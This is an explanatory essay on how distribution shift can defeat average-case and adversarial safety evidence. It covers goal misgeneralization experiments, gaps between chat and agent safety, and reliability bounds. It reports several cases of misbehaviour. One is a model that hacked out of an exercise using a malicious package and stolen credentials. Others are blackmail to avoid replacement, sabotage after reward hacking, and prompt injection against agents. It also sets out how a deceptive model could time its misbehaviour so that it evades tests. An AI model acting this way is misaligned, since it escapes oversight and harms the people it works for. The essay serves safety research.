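# How distribution shift at deployment can defeat average-case and adversarial safety evidence together

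## Safety evidence gathered before deployment, and how it could all fail together

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning system receives in use and those on which its developers trained or tested it. It matters for AI safety because developers must judge a system before they release it, when they can observe its behaviour only on inputs they already have. They rely largely on two kinds of evidence. The first is a good average record on sampled inputs, which suggests that the system usually does what they want. The second comes from deliberately searching for inputs that make the system fail and then training it on whatever they find, which suggests that no serious failure remains. An unsafe system can produce both kinds of evidence if it has learned a wrong goal that leads to the right behaviour on every input tried before release.

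The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by an international group of experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and real use. In one medical case it cites, models with strong benchmark scores gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. It also lists as a main limit of pre-deployment testing that no test can cover every way a model might fail in the future. Neither point shows that a model has a wrong goal, since a model may give an unsafe answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge.

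Developers still base safety arguments on such tests. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claims that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is unlikely to be present unnoticed, given the results of an alignment assessment (tests for behaviour that goes against what developers or users intend). It makes a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, and lists as a limitation that some of this misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* raises the possibility that a model's misalignment arises only on inputs that occur in deployment.

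### The two-part safety argument

The *training distribution* is the range of inputs a system learns from and how often each occurs. The *deployment distribution* is the range of inputs it meets in real use and how often each occurs there. *Pre-deployment inputs* are all the inputs actually used before release in training, testing or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

An *average-case guarantee* bounds the expected loss or failure rate over a stated distribution. For example, "On invoices like last year's, the system makes an error in fewer than one case in 10,000" bounds how often errors happen but not how bad they can be. A *worst-case property* is a statement that something never happens for any member of a stated set, the *input set*. For example, "No invoice causes the system to delete the accounts" is a worst-case property whose input set is every possible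 invoice.

No capable system can be expected to perform well on every input, but a good average is not enough when a single failure could be irreversible. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano therefore proposes requiring a system to meet a low standard on every input and a high standard on average. Behaviour that meets the low standard is "acceptable", and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives Christiano's two conditions on the term. The first is that developers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average. The second is that requiring the model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard training problem much harder.

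These conditions are hard to meet together. A rule that an accounts program must never lose any money would satisfy anyone worried about catastrophe, but no program could keep it, since some invoices are illegible. A rule that the program must never delete the accounts is easy to keep, but would let it pay the whole balance to a fraudster. A rule such as "never pay an invoice that the available records show to be false" falls between the two. A program can keep that rule and still make honest mistakes or fail to do anything interesting, and the essay treats both as acceptable.

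This approach is attractive because average-case training makes the system useful, in a region where errors are small and developers can count them, while the worst-case property rules out catastrophe. Because that property is narrow, there is some hope that it will hold even on inputs nobody has seen. If it does, the system may perform worse when the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution, but it will not do anything catastrophic.

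The safety argument therefore depends on why developers believe the worst-case property holds. A natural method is *adversarial training*, in which a human or automated adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, the developers train the model on those inputs, and the search repeats. When the adversary finds no more failures, the developers infer that no such inputs exist, or that very few do. But the adversary searched only pre-deployment inputs. The worst-case part of the argument was supposed to cover distribution shift, but it relies on the same kind of evidence as the average-case part, which was never expected to cover it.

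### Benign and malign failures

Christiano classifies failures by whether the system stays competent. In a *benign* failure, the system meets a novel situation it does not know how to handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically or serve an outside attacker. In a *malign* failure, the system still behaves competently but pursues an unintended goal. Like human incompetence, benign failures can be disastrous when the stakes are high, but Christiano doubts that eliminating them in the worst case is possible or necessary. Malign failures seem both rarer and easier to rule out on every input, so they are the natural target for the narrow worst-case property.

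The closely related term in machine learning is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent under new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralization, in which the system acts incompetently outside its training distribution, and explains why the remedies differ. A system might plan by predicting the results of its actions and scoring them with a learned reward model. Better predictions should reduce its incompetence. But if the scoring is wrong, better predictions may make matters worse, because the system plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

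In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the system still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, which rules out inability as the cause of the failure. They say a model has a goal in a given setting if its behaviour there is consistent with pursuing that goal, without assuming any inner desire. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. In one of their experiments, an agent that skilfully followed a misleading guide scored far lower than one that acted at random.

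Christiano concedes that the boundary between benign and malign is sometimes blurred. A system might estimate a person's preferences slightly wrongly, then search every available strategy for the one that best satisfies that estimate. The original error is only an inaccuracy, but the search turns it into something that works against the person.

### An example: the payment assistant

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant to pay its bills. Clerks check each invoice against the delivery records, which the assistant can also read, and approve all the genuine ones and no others. The developers reward the assistant for paying only genuine invoices. This reward is correct, but the invoices approved during training are exactly the ones the company owes, so two goals fit the reward equally well. The company wants the assistant to pay what is owed. "Pay what is approved" is a *proxy goal*, an unintended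 goal that calls for the same behaviour as the intended one on most or all pre-deployment inputs.

Suppose the assistant has learned the proxy goal. The developers test it on 50,000 new invoices, and it pays every genuine one and refuses the rest. Red-teamers then submit invoices with forged letterheads or altered bank details, as well as duplicate bills. The clerks reject these as usual, but in the early rounds the assistant misreads some rejection notes and pays a few. The developers train it on those cases, which may only make it more attentive to approvals, and after some weeks the red team finds no more failures.

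The company now releases the assistant and hands the clerks' work to another AI system, which approves any invoice that is correctly filled in. A supplier bills for goods it never delivered. The other system approves the invoice, and the assistant pays it even though the delivery records show no delivery. The assistant reads the invoice correctly, chooses the right account and sends the money on time. The failure is malign in Christiano's sense, although it required no ill will.

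| Invoice | "Pay what is owed" | "Pay what is approved" | Present before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and owed | Pays | Pays | Yes |
| Neither approved nor owed | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| Approved but not owed | Refuses | Pays | No |
| Owed but not approved | Pays | Refuses | No |

A *distinguishing input* is one on which the intended goal and a proxy goal require different behaviour, such as an invoice that is approved but not owed, or owed but not approved. A tester could have made one in a minute by stamping a forged invoice as approved, but nobody did because everyone saw approvals as a fixed part of how the office worked, not as something to vary.

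Shah and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case, in which an assistant learned to arrange someone's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic and keeps booking restaurants when the person would rather meet by video. Its training took place entirely without a pandemic. Many other conditions also stay constant throughout any training period, and it is much easier to see which one mattered after it has changed.

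### The argument in four premises

The example has a general form:

1. A model can learn a goal that matches the intended goal on all pre-deployment inputs.
2. Average-case evidence supports conclusions only about the distribution that the developers sampled.
3. Adversarial training supports conclusions only about inputs that the adversary could produce.
4. Deployment brings distinguishing inputs that neither the sample nor the adversary reached.

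If all four hold, both kinds of evidence can look clean while the model is unsafe, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Premise 1 can be stated mathematically. Let *P* be the set of pre-deployment inputs, and let *f* and *g* be two models, one with the intended goal and one with the proxy goal. If *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *P*, then any score that depends only on outputs over *P* is the same for both. Shah and colleagues need only a weaker condition, that two models both score well in training and differ afterwards. Which model training produces then depends on inductive biases (the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

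A better reward does not remove the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that goal misgeneralization can occur even when developers specify the goal perfectly, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that optimizing an objective does not guarantee a model that pursues it rather than some proxy. The premise is only that this can happen, and Shah and colleagues grant that their framework does not predict whether training will yield the intended goal or another. The argument limits what the evidence establishes but does not give a probability that a particular model is unsafe.

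Premise 2 applies even when developers include acceptability in the training objective. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that this gives only an average-case guarantee of acceptability, and only if there is no distribution shift. The payment assistant's 50,000 clean results are still good evidence about invoices that clerks have checked, but the assistant no longer receives such invoices.

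More red-teaming would have caught the stamped forgery, so premise 3 depends on inputs that more effort cannot reach. The same essay mentions one kind, future situations that nobody can predict in complete detail. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, adds inputs that are too dangerous to try. Testing directly whether a system would turn down a real opportunity to escape human control requires giving it one, and if the system took it, there might be no second attempt. Fewer tests are safe as systems become more capable, because more situations contain a dangerous option.

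Premise 4 is a factual claim whose truth varies from case to case. Invoices in an unfamiliar typeface would also be a distribution shift, but the two goals would still lead to the same behaviour. The argument works only if conditions change in a way that affects behaviour and that testers had not thought to include.

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes what the same model did in a hacking exercise. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a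 real security company's database. Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us". Anthropic had never run a test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. When it built one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

This is good evidence that an assessment that finds no problems can miss a condition under which failure is common. It is much weaker evidence for premise 1, because Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. The incident also happened during a pre-release evaluation, without the safeguards used with the released models, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

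An assistant that pays what is owed would pass the sampling test and withstand the red team's attacks, and so would one that pays what is approved. The red team's failure to find anything does count against other faults, such as erratic behaviour on odd-looking invoices, but it gives no reason to favour one of these two goals over the other. Neither test included inputs on which the two goals lead to different payments. This gap is a *shared cause*, a single condition that makes several pieces of evidence fail at the same time, and the chance of joint failure depends on how likely that condition is.

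Carlsmith cautions against taking this argument too far. People can be quite confident that a best friend would not commit murder, even if the friend has never had the chance, and the first crewed Moon landing succeeded. A system also needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will meet, which are far fewer than the conceivable ones. These points are fair, but trust in a friend draws on long experience of how human motives carry over from small matters to large ones. The comparable knowledge about the payment assistant would be how its training method selects among goals that fit the training data equally well, or what the assistant computes when it decides to pay.

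Two kinds of claim might supply some of that knowledge before a distinguishing input turns up. Developers could try to prove that a worst-case property holds over a whole input set, such as every combination of invoice, approval and delivery record, including those nobody sampled. Or they could try to establish a *mechanism-level property*, which is a statement about a model's internal computation rather than its sampled outputs. An example is that the decision to pay depends on the delivery record and never on the approval alone. But someone has to choose the input set and check the interpretation of the mechanism using what is available before release. The four premises don't settle whether such properties avoid the dependence on pre-deployment inputs or only make it harder to see.

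## Goal misgeneralization and how often it is seen

The first of the four premises is that a model can learn a goal that matches the intended one on every pre-deployment input. Experiments with small game-playing agents have shown that this happens. Studies of language models have produced far more data, but most of them measure whether good behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another. That is slightly different, because good behaviour can fail to carry over for reasons other than a wrong goal.

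### Two definitions

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines goal misgeneralization for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Developers train the agent on a reward *R*, which the paper calls the intended objective, and the agent then enters a changed environment. Its goal has misgeneralized if it still acts capably but now earns little of *R* because it appears to optimize some other reward *R*′.

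The word "appears" needs a test, and the paper supplies one by comparing two explanations of what the agent did. Write τ for a trajectory, the full record of states and actions in one run. The run may have come from an agent pursuing some goal, or from a "device", a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action with no goal behind it. Averaging over the candidate goals, each weighted by its prior probability η(*R*), gives the probability of the run on the first explanation:

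*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

Averaging over candidate rules in the same way gives *p*_device(τ). A policy (the agent's learned way of choosing actions) undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the new environment, its reward is low and *p*_agent(τ) is greater than *p*_device(τ) on average over its runs. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each *R* is proportional to *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*), so the goal that fits best is the *R* with the highest value of this product.

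The researchers tested this on paths they constructed through a small grid. A path straight to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while one that wandered at random until it reached a memorized route had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is feasible there because the only candidate goals are squares of the grid. For a large system, a useful prior over goals is hard to define and the sums quickly become intractable, so in most experiments researchers judge by looking at the behaviour.

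Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, outlined earlier, applies to any learning system. The model must pursue an unintended goal while still being capable of the intended one. It is capable if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief extra training, would make it perform the intended task well in the new setting. A goal counts as the model's own only if the model performs the corresponding task well without any tuning.

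The two definitions disagree about a system that has lost the means to do what its developers want. Suppose the company in the earlier example had also cut the payment assistant off from the delivery records. The assistant would keep paying approved invoices competently. Its goal would have misgeneralized by the first definition but not by the second, since no quick tuning would let it find out what the company owes. The second definition is more useful for judging premise 1 because it excludes failures that better information alone would fix.

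Both definitions exclude a plain loss of capability. Shah and colleagues show the difference with their agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a misleading guide instead, it kept its skill but followed the guide and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties.

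Goal misgeneralization differs from *specification gaming*, in which the reward function is flawed and the unwanted behaviour therefore scores well on it. In goal misgeneralization, the unwanted behaviour scores badly on the reward that the developers used in training. Developers can therefore tell the two apart by using the training reward to score what the system did in the new setting. Deliberate pretence is a special and more dangerous case of goal misgeneralization, in which a model knows that its developers do not want what it is pursuing and behaves well in training so that they will not shut it down.

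### CoinRun

An early demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They generated 100,000 different levels so that the agent could not succeed by memorizing routes. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably in these levels.

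They then changed only the coin's position, placing it at a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" had earned the same amount on every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn.

"Go to the end" is still ambiguous, since the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. They also examined the *critic*, a second part of the system that guides the agent's learning by estimating how much reward to expect from each situation. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, whether or not the coin was there, with no discernible difference.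 So the two parts had learned different proxies, neither of which was the coin. Someone who had inspected only the critic would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more often, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level would pursue them anywhere. They also made the coin invisible to the original agent and found that it scored almost the same, which confirmed that it had been ignoring the coin.

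The 2% figure offers limited reassurance, because a developer who does not know what to vary may gain nothing even from many examples. The 100,000 levels already varied in layout, enemies and obstacles, but this did not help because the coin's position never changed. Some failures also take more variation to fix. In a maze game from the same study, a mouse trained to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and these agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

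A second maze experiment shows that an observer may not be able to tell from training which goal the designers intended. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it was then offered a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it took the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This counts as goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, but not if they wanted it to seek yellow objects, and the training reward was the same for both goals.

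Premise 1 requires a perfect match on pre-deployment inputs, but a weaker match can be enough. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent earns reward for apples, loses it when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy a monster on contact. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. After the first 25 steps it had often destroyed all the monsters, yet it kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. The agent caused this distribution shift itself by destroying the monsters. In training it had received reward for apples and never for shields, so its experience contained the information needed to distinguish the two goals, but an agent with the wrong goal still scored well enough. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced levels without monsters and did not make this mistake.

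*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but stop correlating with it later. The paper describes both conditions as weak because almost every real task meets them. They are not sufficient, because the model may still learn the intended goal. The paper predicts that the model will learn the proxy instead when the proxy depends on simpler features or is achieved more often along the way, as collecting keys is in a game that rewards only opening chests.

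That is a reason to expect the failure to be possible in most settings, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Shah and colleagues concede that they deliberately designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, so the examples are weak evidence of how likely it is. They suggest varying the features that stay fixed in training and measuring what fraction of them cause the failure. That fraction would be the right number for assessing premise 1.

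### A hard case: InstructGPT

Language models can show the same pattern. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When then given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a closer parallel to CoinRun. The correct choice in its multiple-choice training questions was always A, and the model learned to choose answers by their position.

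In both cases the experimenters knew exactly what the training data contained. With a real product, it can be hard to tell whether a failure is goal misgeneralization. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant model, on people's preferences between answers, with the aim of making it helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave a paragraph of practical tips.

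One explanation is that training contained few harmful questions. On innocuous ones, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" lead to the same behaviour, and the model may have learned the first. This would be goal misgeneralization if the labellers (the people who compared the answers) would have preferred a refusal had they seen this question. But OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the tips. If so, the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault lay in the instructions.

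The answer depends on a preference that the labellers may never have expressed. Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's creators, who guessed that the rewards for such harmful answers were noisy because some labellers favoured them and others marked them down. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. The distinction matters because more varied questions would help against a misgeneralized goal, but if the instructions were wrong, such questions would only give labellers more chances to reward harmful answers. Since either problem can produce bad answers, one cannot estimate how often goal misgeneralization occurs by counting bad answers from deployed models.

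### Refusals in chat and actions by agents

The largest body of recent evidence concerns a distribution shift that developers cause themselves. They do much of their safety training and testing on conversations, and then they or their customers turn the model into an *agent* by connecting it to software tools that let it send email, change records or run code.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give reasons to doubt that safety in chat tests carries over to agents. A chat test usually describes a situation briefly, makes the morally relevant fact plain, and often offers a few fixed answers. An agent reads long streams of files and messages in which nobody has pointed out that fact. It builds its own plan from small actions that may each look harmless, and its later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. The software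 around it also prompts it to plan and gives it memory. They argue that alignment training has the same weakness, since it mostly compares short text answers. They call their evidence preliminary and treat the matter as an open empirical question.

That evidence includes a result from *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). According to *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026), the researchers gave a model factual knowledge about ways to cheat its reward, then trained it in environments where cheating was possible. At about the point when it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that standard reinforcement learning from human feedback then made the model behave well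 in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. The misbehaviour began with an exploitable reward, so its origin is closer to specification gaming. But the model's behaviour after the later training fits the pattern in premise 1, because a tester who used only chat inputs would have passed the model.

That model was misaligned by design. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six ordinary models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a harmful request in its text but carried it out through tool calls. Even with safety instructions added to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), 219 such cases remained.

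Gupta, Saha and colleagues (October 2026) measure the gap more exactly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They wrote 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request came in three matched versions: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus the kind of pressure that attackers use. They used fixed rules to judge whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected data or skipped a required authorization. The main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call once tools were available. A low refusal rate in chat therefore does not in itself raise or lower a model's score.

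| Model | Harmful requests it refused in chat | Of those, unsafe calls with tools | The same, with safety reminders in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 4% |

The variation between models matters as much as the overall failure rate. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused almost equally often in chat, yet one failed more than twice as often as the other with tools, so chat refusals were a poor predictor of agent behaviour. Model size does not explain the ranking. Added pressure changed the failure rates little compared with the gap that already existed, and it slightly lowered Gemma's rate. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those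 calls was unsafe.

The design has an important weakness because the wording of the prompts changed together with the setting. The chat prompts did not mention tools, while the other versions named specific tools to use. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the failures to tools alone. Language models often change their answers after small changes in wording, so some of these refusals might have disappeared in chat too with the same rewording. The study also used fairly small open models, and the researchers scored the tool calls without carrying them out.

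*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests larger models in more realistic surroundings. Its 120 test cases place agents in simulated workplaces with files, email and web access, and hide hostile instructions in material that the agent would read during ordinary work. The attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of five models, and in 75% against GPT-5.1, the least resistant. The success rate against the same Claude model rose from 40.0% to 48.6% when the researchers changed only the software framework that connected it to its tools. A developer who tests a model in one framework therefore cannot assume the same result in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or took a destructive action, though, while GPT-5.1 did both in about 60% of the relevant cases.

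Wei and colleagues conclude that models which refuse harmful requests in chat comply under these attacks, but the main experiment does not include a matched chat test, so it cannot show how much less safe the models were as agents than in chat. They also refined the attacks against leading models, so the success rates measure vulnerability to a skilled attacker, not how often agents go wrong unprovoked. An agent that follows planted instructions may also just have been fooled, and Christiano would class serving an outside attacker as a benign failure, however much damage it does. Although ClawSafety is good evidence that chat results are not enough to establish how safe an agent is, it is only weak evidence that any of these models had learned a proxy goal.

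The problem also occurs outside tool use. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) tested image-and-text models that had received safety training on single exchanges. They lost more than 40% of their safety score when tested on longer conversations. Training on longer conversations improved behaviour in both settings. Transfer may therefore be easier from complicated settings to simple ones, although developers usually work from simple to complicated.

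### Training that did carry over

Two experiments from 2026 found substantial transfer in the harder direction or across subject matter. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 3.6-27B write its own training tasks from a model spec (a written statement of how a model should behave), answer them and grade the answers. The training tasks were all single chat exchanges about ethical dilemmas, and the trained model was then tested on longer agentic tasks.

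The model's harm score on AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent carries out harmful requests, fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while its performance on harmless tasks stayed the same. The drop was much larger on Agentic Misalignment, where the rate of misaligned actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. In that test, an agent with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be replaced and can try to prevent this by unethical means such as blackmail.

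During training, the model had to write its tasks in pairs that differed only in one fact that changed the right answer, such as whether the agent had proper authorization. This requirement is directly relevant to distinguishing inputs. For the payment assistant, a pair might be two approved invoices, one with a delivery on record and one without. Zhang and colleagues did not test the pairing separately, so how much it contributed to the result is unknown.

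Zhang and colleagues did test other parts of the method, and the benefit depended on them. Rewarding the model only for following the spec left it slightly worse on AgentHarm than before, at 26.7. Grading only with task-specific criteria helped on AgentHarm but did little on Agentic Misalignment. When the researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning at test time, its misalignment rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, still well below the 84.0% of the untrained model without reasoning. A developer who tested the model with reasoning but deployed it without, to make it faster, could therefore lose much of the gain. The researchers also note that models may recognize an alignment test as a test, and they leave the effect on their results to future work.

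Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked a similar question about subject matter. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They then compared this model with one that had received the same amount of training without those conversations. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the training set, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and 3 tests showed a significant decline.

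A stricter version used only conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and of cheating on coding problems that have no honest solution. Its score on the coding test rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, so the training did transfer, but far from completely. The researchers also ran a control on the multi-domain conversations, rewarding general helpfulness instead of the desired traits, and saw no significant improvement on any of ten representative tests. The transfer evidently came from the behaviour they rewarded, not from the conversations alone.

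More refusals might explain part of this, since a model that declines everything will look safe on many tests. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when the comparison included only questions that both models had answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The model may have become better at recognizing tests, which is harder to rule out. Jagadeesh and colleagues addressed this with 16 tests based on data from real use, which should be harder to distinguish from deployment. The trained model did better on 14 of them, so artificial-looking questions are unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the average gain on those 16 tests was only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the full set. The difference might come from what the tests measure, or part of the larger gain might exist only on tests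 that look like tests.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that model developers' safety training may not generalize to complex agentic settings. However, the gains from additional safety training in the study persisted through later training for helpfulness, whereas earlier work had mostly found that further training easily undoes safety.

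### How the two sets of results fit together

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different comparisons. Gupta and colleagues compared the same model's behaviour in two settings and found a gap. The SIGMA and OpenAI experiments compared a model with and without extra training, and found an improvement in settings outside that training. Chat training may make a model safer as an agent and still leave it less safe as an agent than in chat. Gupta and colleagues also tested models as their developers had released them, while the other two teams designed their training data to teach general principles or traits and then checked whether these carried over to other settings.

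Safety training does sometimes fail to carry over to new settings, and the size of the failure depends heavily on how developers train the model. The argument needs only a weak version of premise 1, which is still consistent with the evidence: training can leave a model that behaves well wherever its developers have looked and badly somewhere else, and its score where they looked may be a poor guide to its score elsewhere. A stronger version, that safety training teaches only habits tied to its own examples, is hard to reconcile with a model that learned from health conversations to cheat less at coding. The shortcomings of present methods may not be the only cause of the failure. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) argues that doing a task safely can be inherently more complex to learn than just doing it.

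None of the language-model studies of carry-over establishes what goal a model has. A model might make an unsafe tool call because it learned a proxy such as "decline in words when a request sounds harmful", because it failed to recognize the harm in an unfamiliar format, or because its training never covered the case. In CoinRun, researchers could separate such explanations by moving the coin and the wall one at a time. The nearest equivalent for language models is to change one feature of a situation and keep everything else fixed. The matched prompts of Gupta and colleagues come close to this but do not achieve it.

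The favourable results are limited to tests that researchers already had, and a developer who adopts one of these tests before release adds it to the pre-deployment inputs. A record of 44 out of 53 is a reason to expect better behaviour on similar tests. How far that expectation extends to the deployment distribution depends on what an average over known inputs can guarantee.

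## What average-case performance guarantees cover

According to premise 2, average-case evidence supports conclusions only about the distribution that the developers sampled. Even in the easiest case, where the deployment distribution is identical to the sampled one, a clean record covers less future use than one might expect.

### When nothing shifts

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives a simple model of this case. A system has a fixed but unknown probability *p* of behaving acceptably on each trial, and every trial, before or after release, is an independent draw from the same distribution. Before testing, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 counts as equally likely (a uniform prior). After *n* trials without a failure, Bayes' rule gives *p* the probability density (*n* + 1)*p*^n, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging *p*^m over that density gives the chance that the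 next *m* trials are clean too:

∫₀¹ *p*^m (*n* + 1) *p*^n d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

The chance of at least one failure is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 1,000,000 clean trials, it is about 1% for the next 10,000 trials and about 50% for the next 1,000,000. A clean record gives strong assurance only when the number of later uses is much smaller than the number of test trials. Developers of popular AI systems usually lack this assurance, because users soon run a system far more often than its testers did.

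The uniform prior is pessimistic about a carefully built system, since it starts with a 99% chance that the failure rate is above 1%. But the essay reaches nearly the same figure from a quite different assumption, a deceptive model that aims to misbehave at least once after release and cannot tell testing from deployment. The best such a model can do is misbehave at random, with its chance *p* of behaving well on each input set to maximize *p*^n(1 − *p*^m), the probability that it passes every test and then misbehaves at least once. At the maximum, *p*^m = *n*/(*n* + *m*), so a model of this kind that has passed its tests will misbehave in deployment with probability *m*/(*n* + *m*).

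The risk is lower if one failure is tolerable and only a second does lasting damage. For large *n* and *m*, the chance of two or more failures is roughly the square of the chance of one or more, so the two figures above fall to about 0.01% and 25%.

Engineers faced this problem long before machine learning. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) mentions a processor for urban trains whose probability of failure must be below 10⁻¹² per hour. By the formula above, a test would have to run without failure for a trillion hours, or more than 100 million years, to support that figure. The paper adds that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only a long failure-free run afterwards can restore confidence. The same applies to a model that developers retrain after finding a failure, because the earlier clean trials tested a different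 model.

All these figures assume that *p* is the same before and after release, but we can't assume this under a distribution shift. The payment assistant passed 50,000 tests, so the formula gives a 17% chance of at least one wrong payment in the next 10,000 invoices. Suppose the new approval system wrongly approves one invoice in 1,000. The assistant will then pay about ten false invoices out of 10,000, and the chance that it pays none is less than one in 10,000. More testing on invoices checked by clerks would lower the 17% estimate without changing how many false invoices the assistant is likely to pay under the new system.

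Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about ordinary software. Test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs in use, and a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, so they could not convert a reliability figure for one environment into a figure for another. The requirement is stricter for a model that might be checking its inputs for signs of a test. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that guaranteeing identical distributions seems to require that they have no detectable differences, and even the date differs between them.

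### A bound that allows for a shift

Learning theory does offer a guarantee for the case in which the distributions differ. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a yes-or-no decision rule *h* that a system learns on a source distribution *S* and then applies to a target distribution *T*. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. If ε_S(*h*) and ε_T(*h*) are the rule's error rates on the two distributions, then

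ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

The last term, λ, is the combined error on *S* and *T* of the best joint hypothesis *h*\*, the rule that minimizes this combined error. If no rule works well on both, we cannot expect training on the source to produce one that works on the target.

The middle term, *d*, measures the divergence between *S* and *T*. Any two rules that the system could have learned disagree with each other at some rate on *S* and at some rate on *T*. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules.

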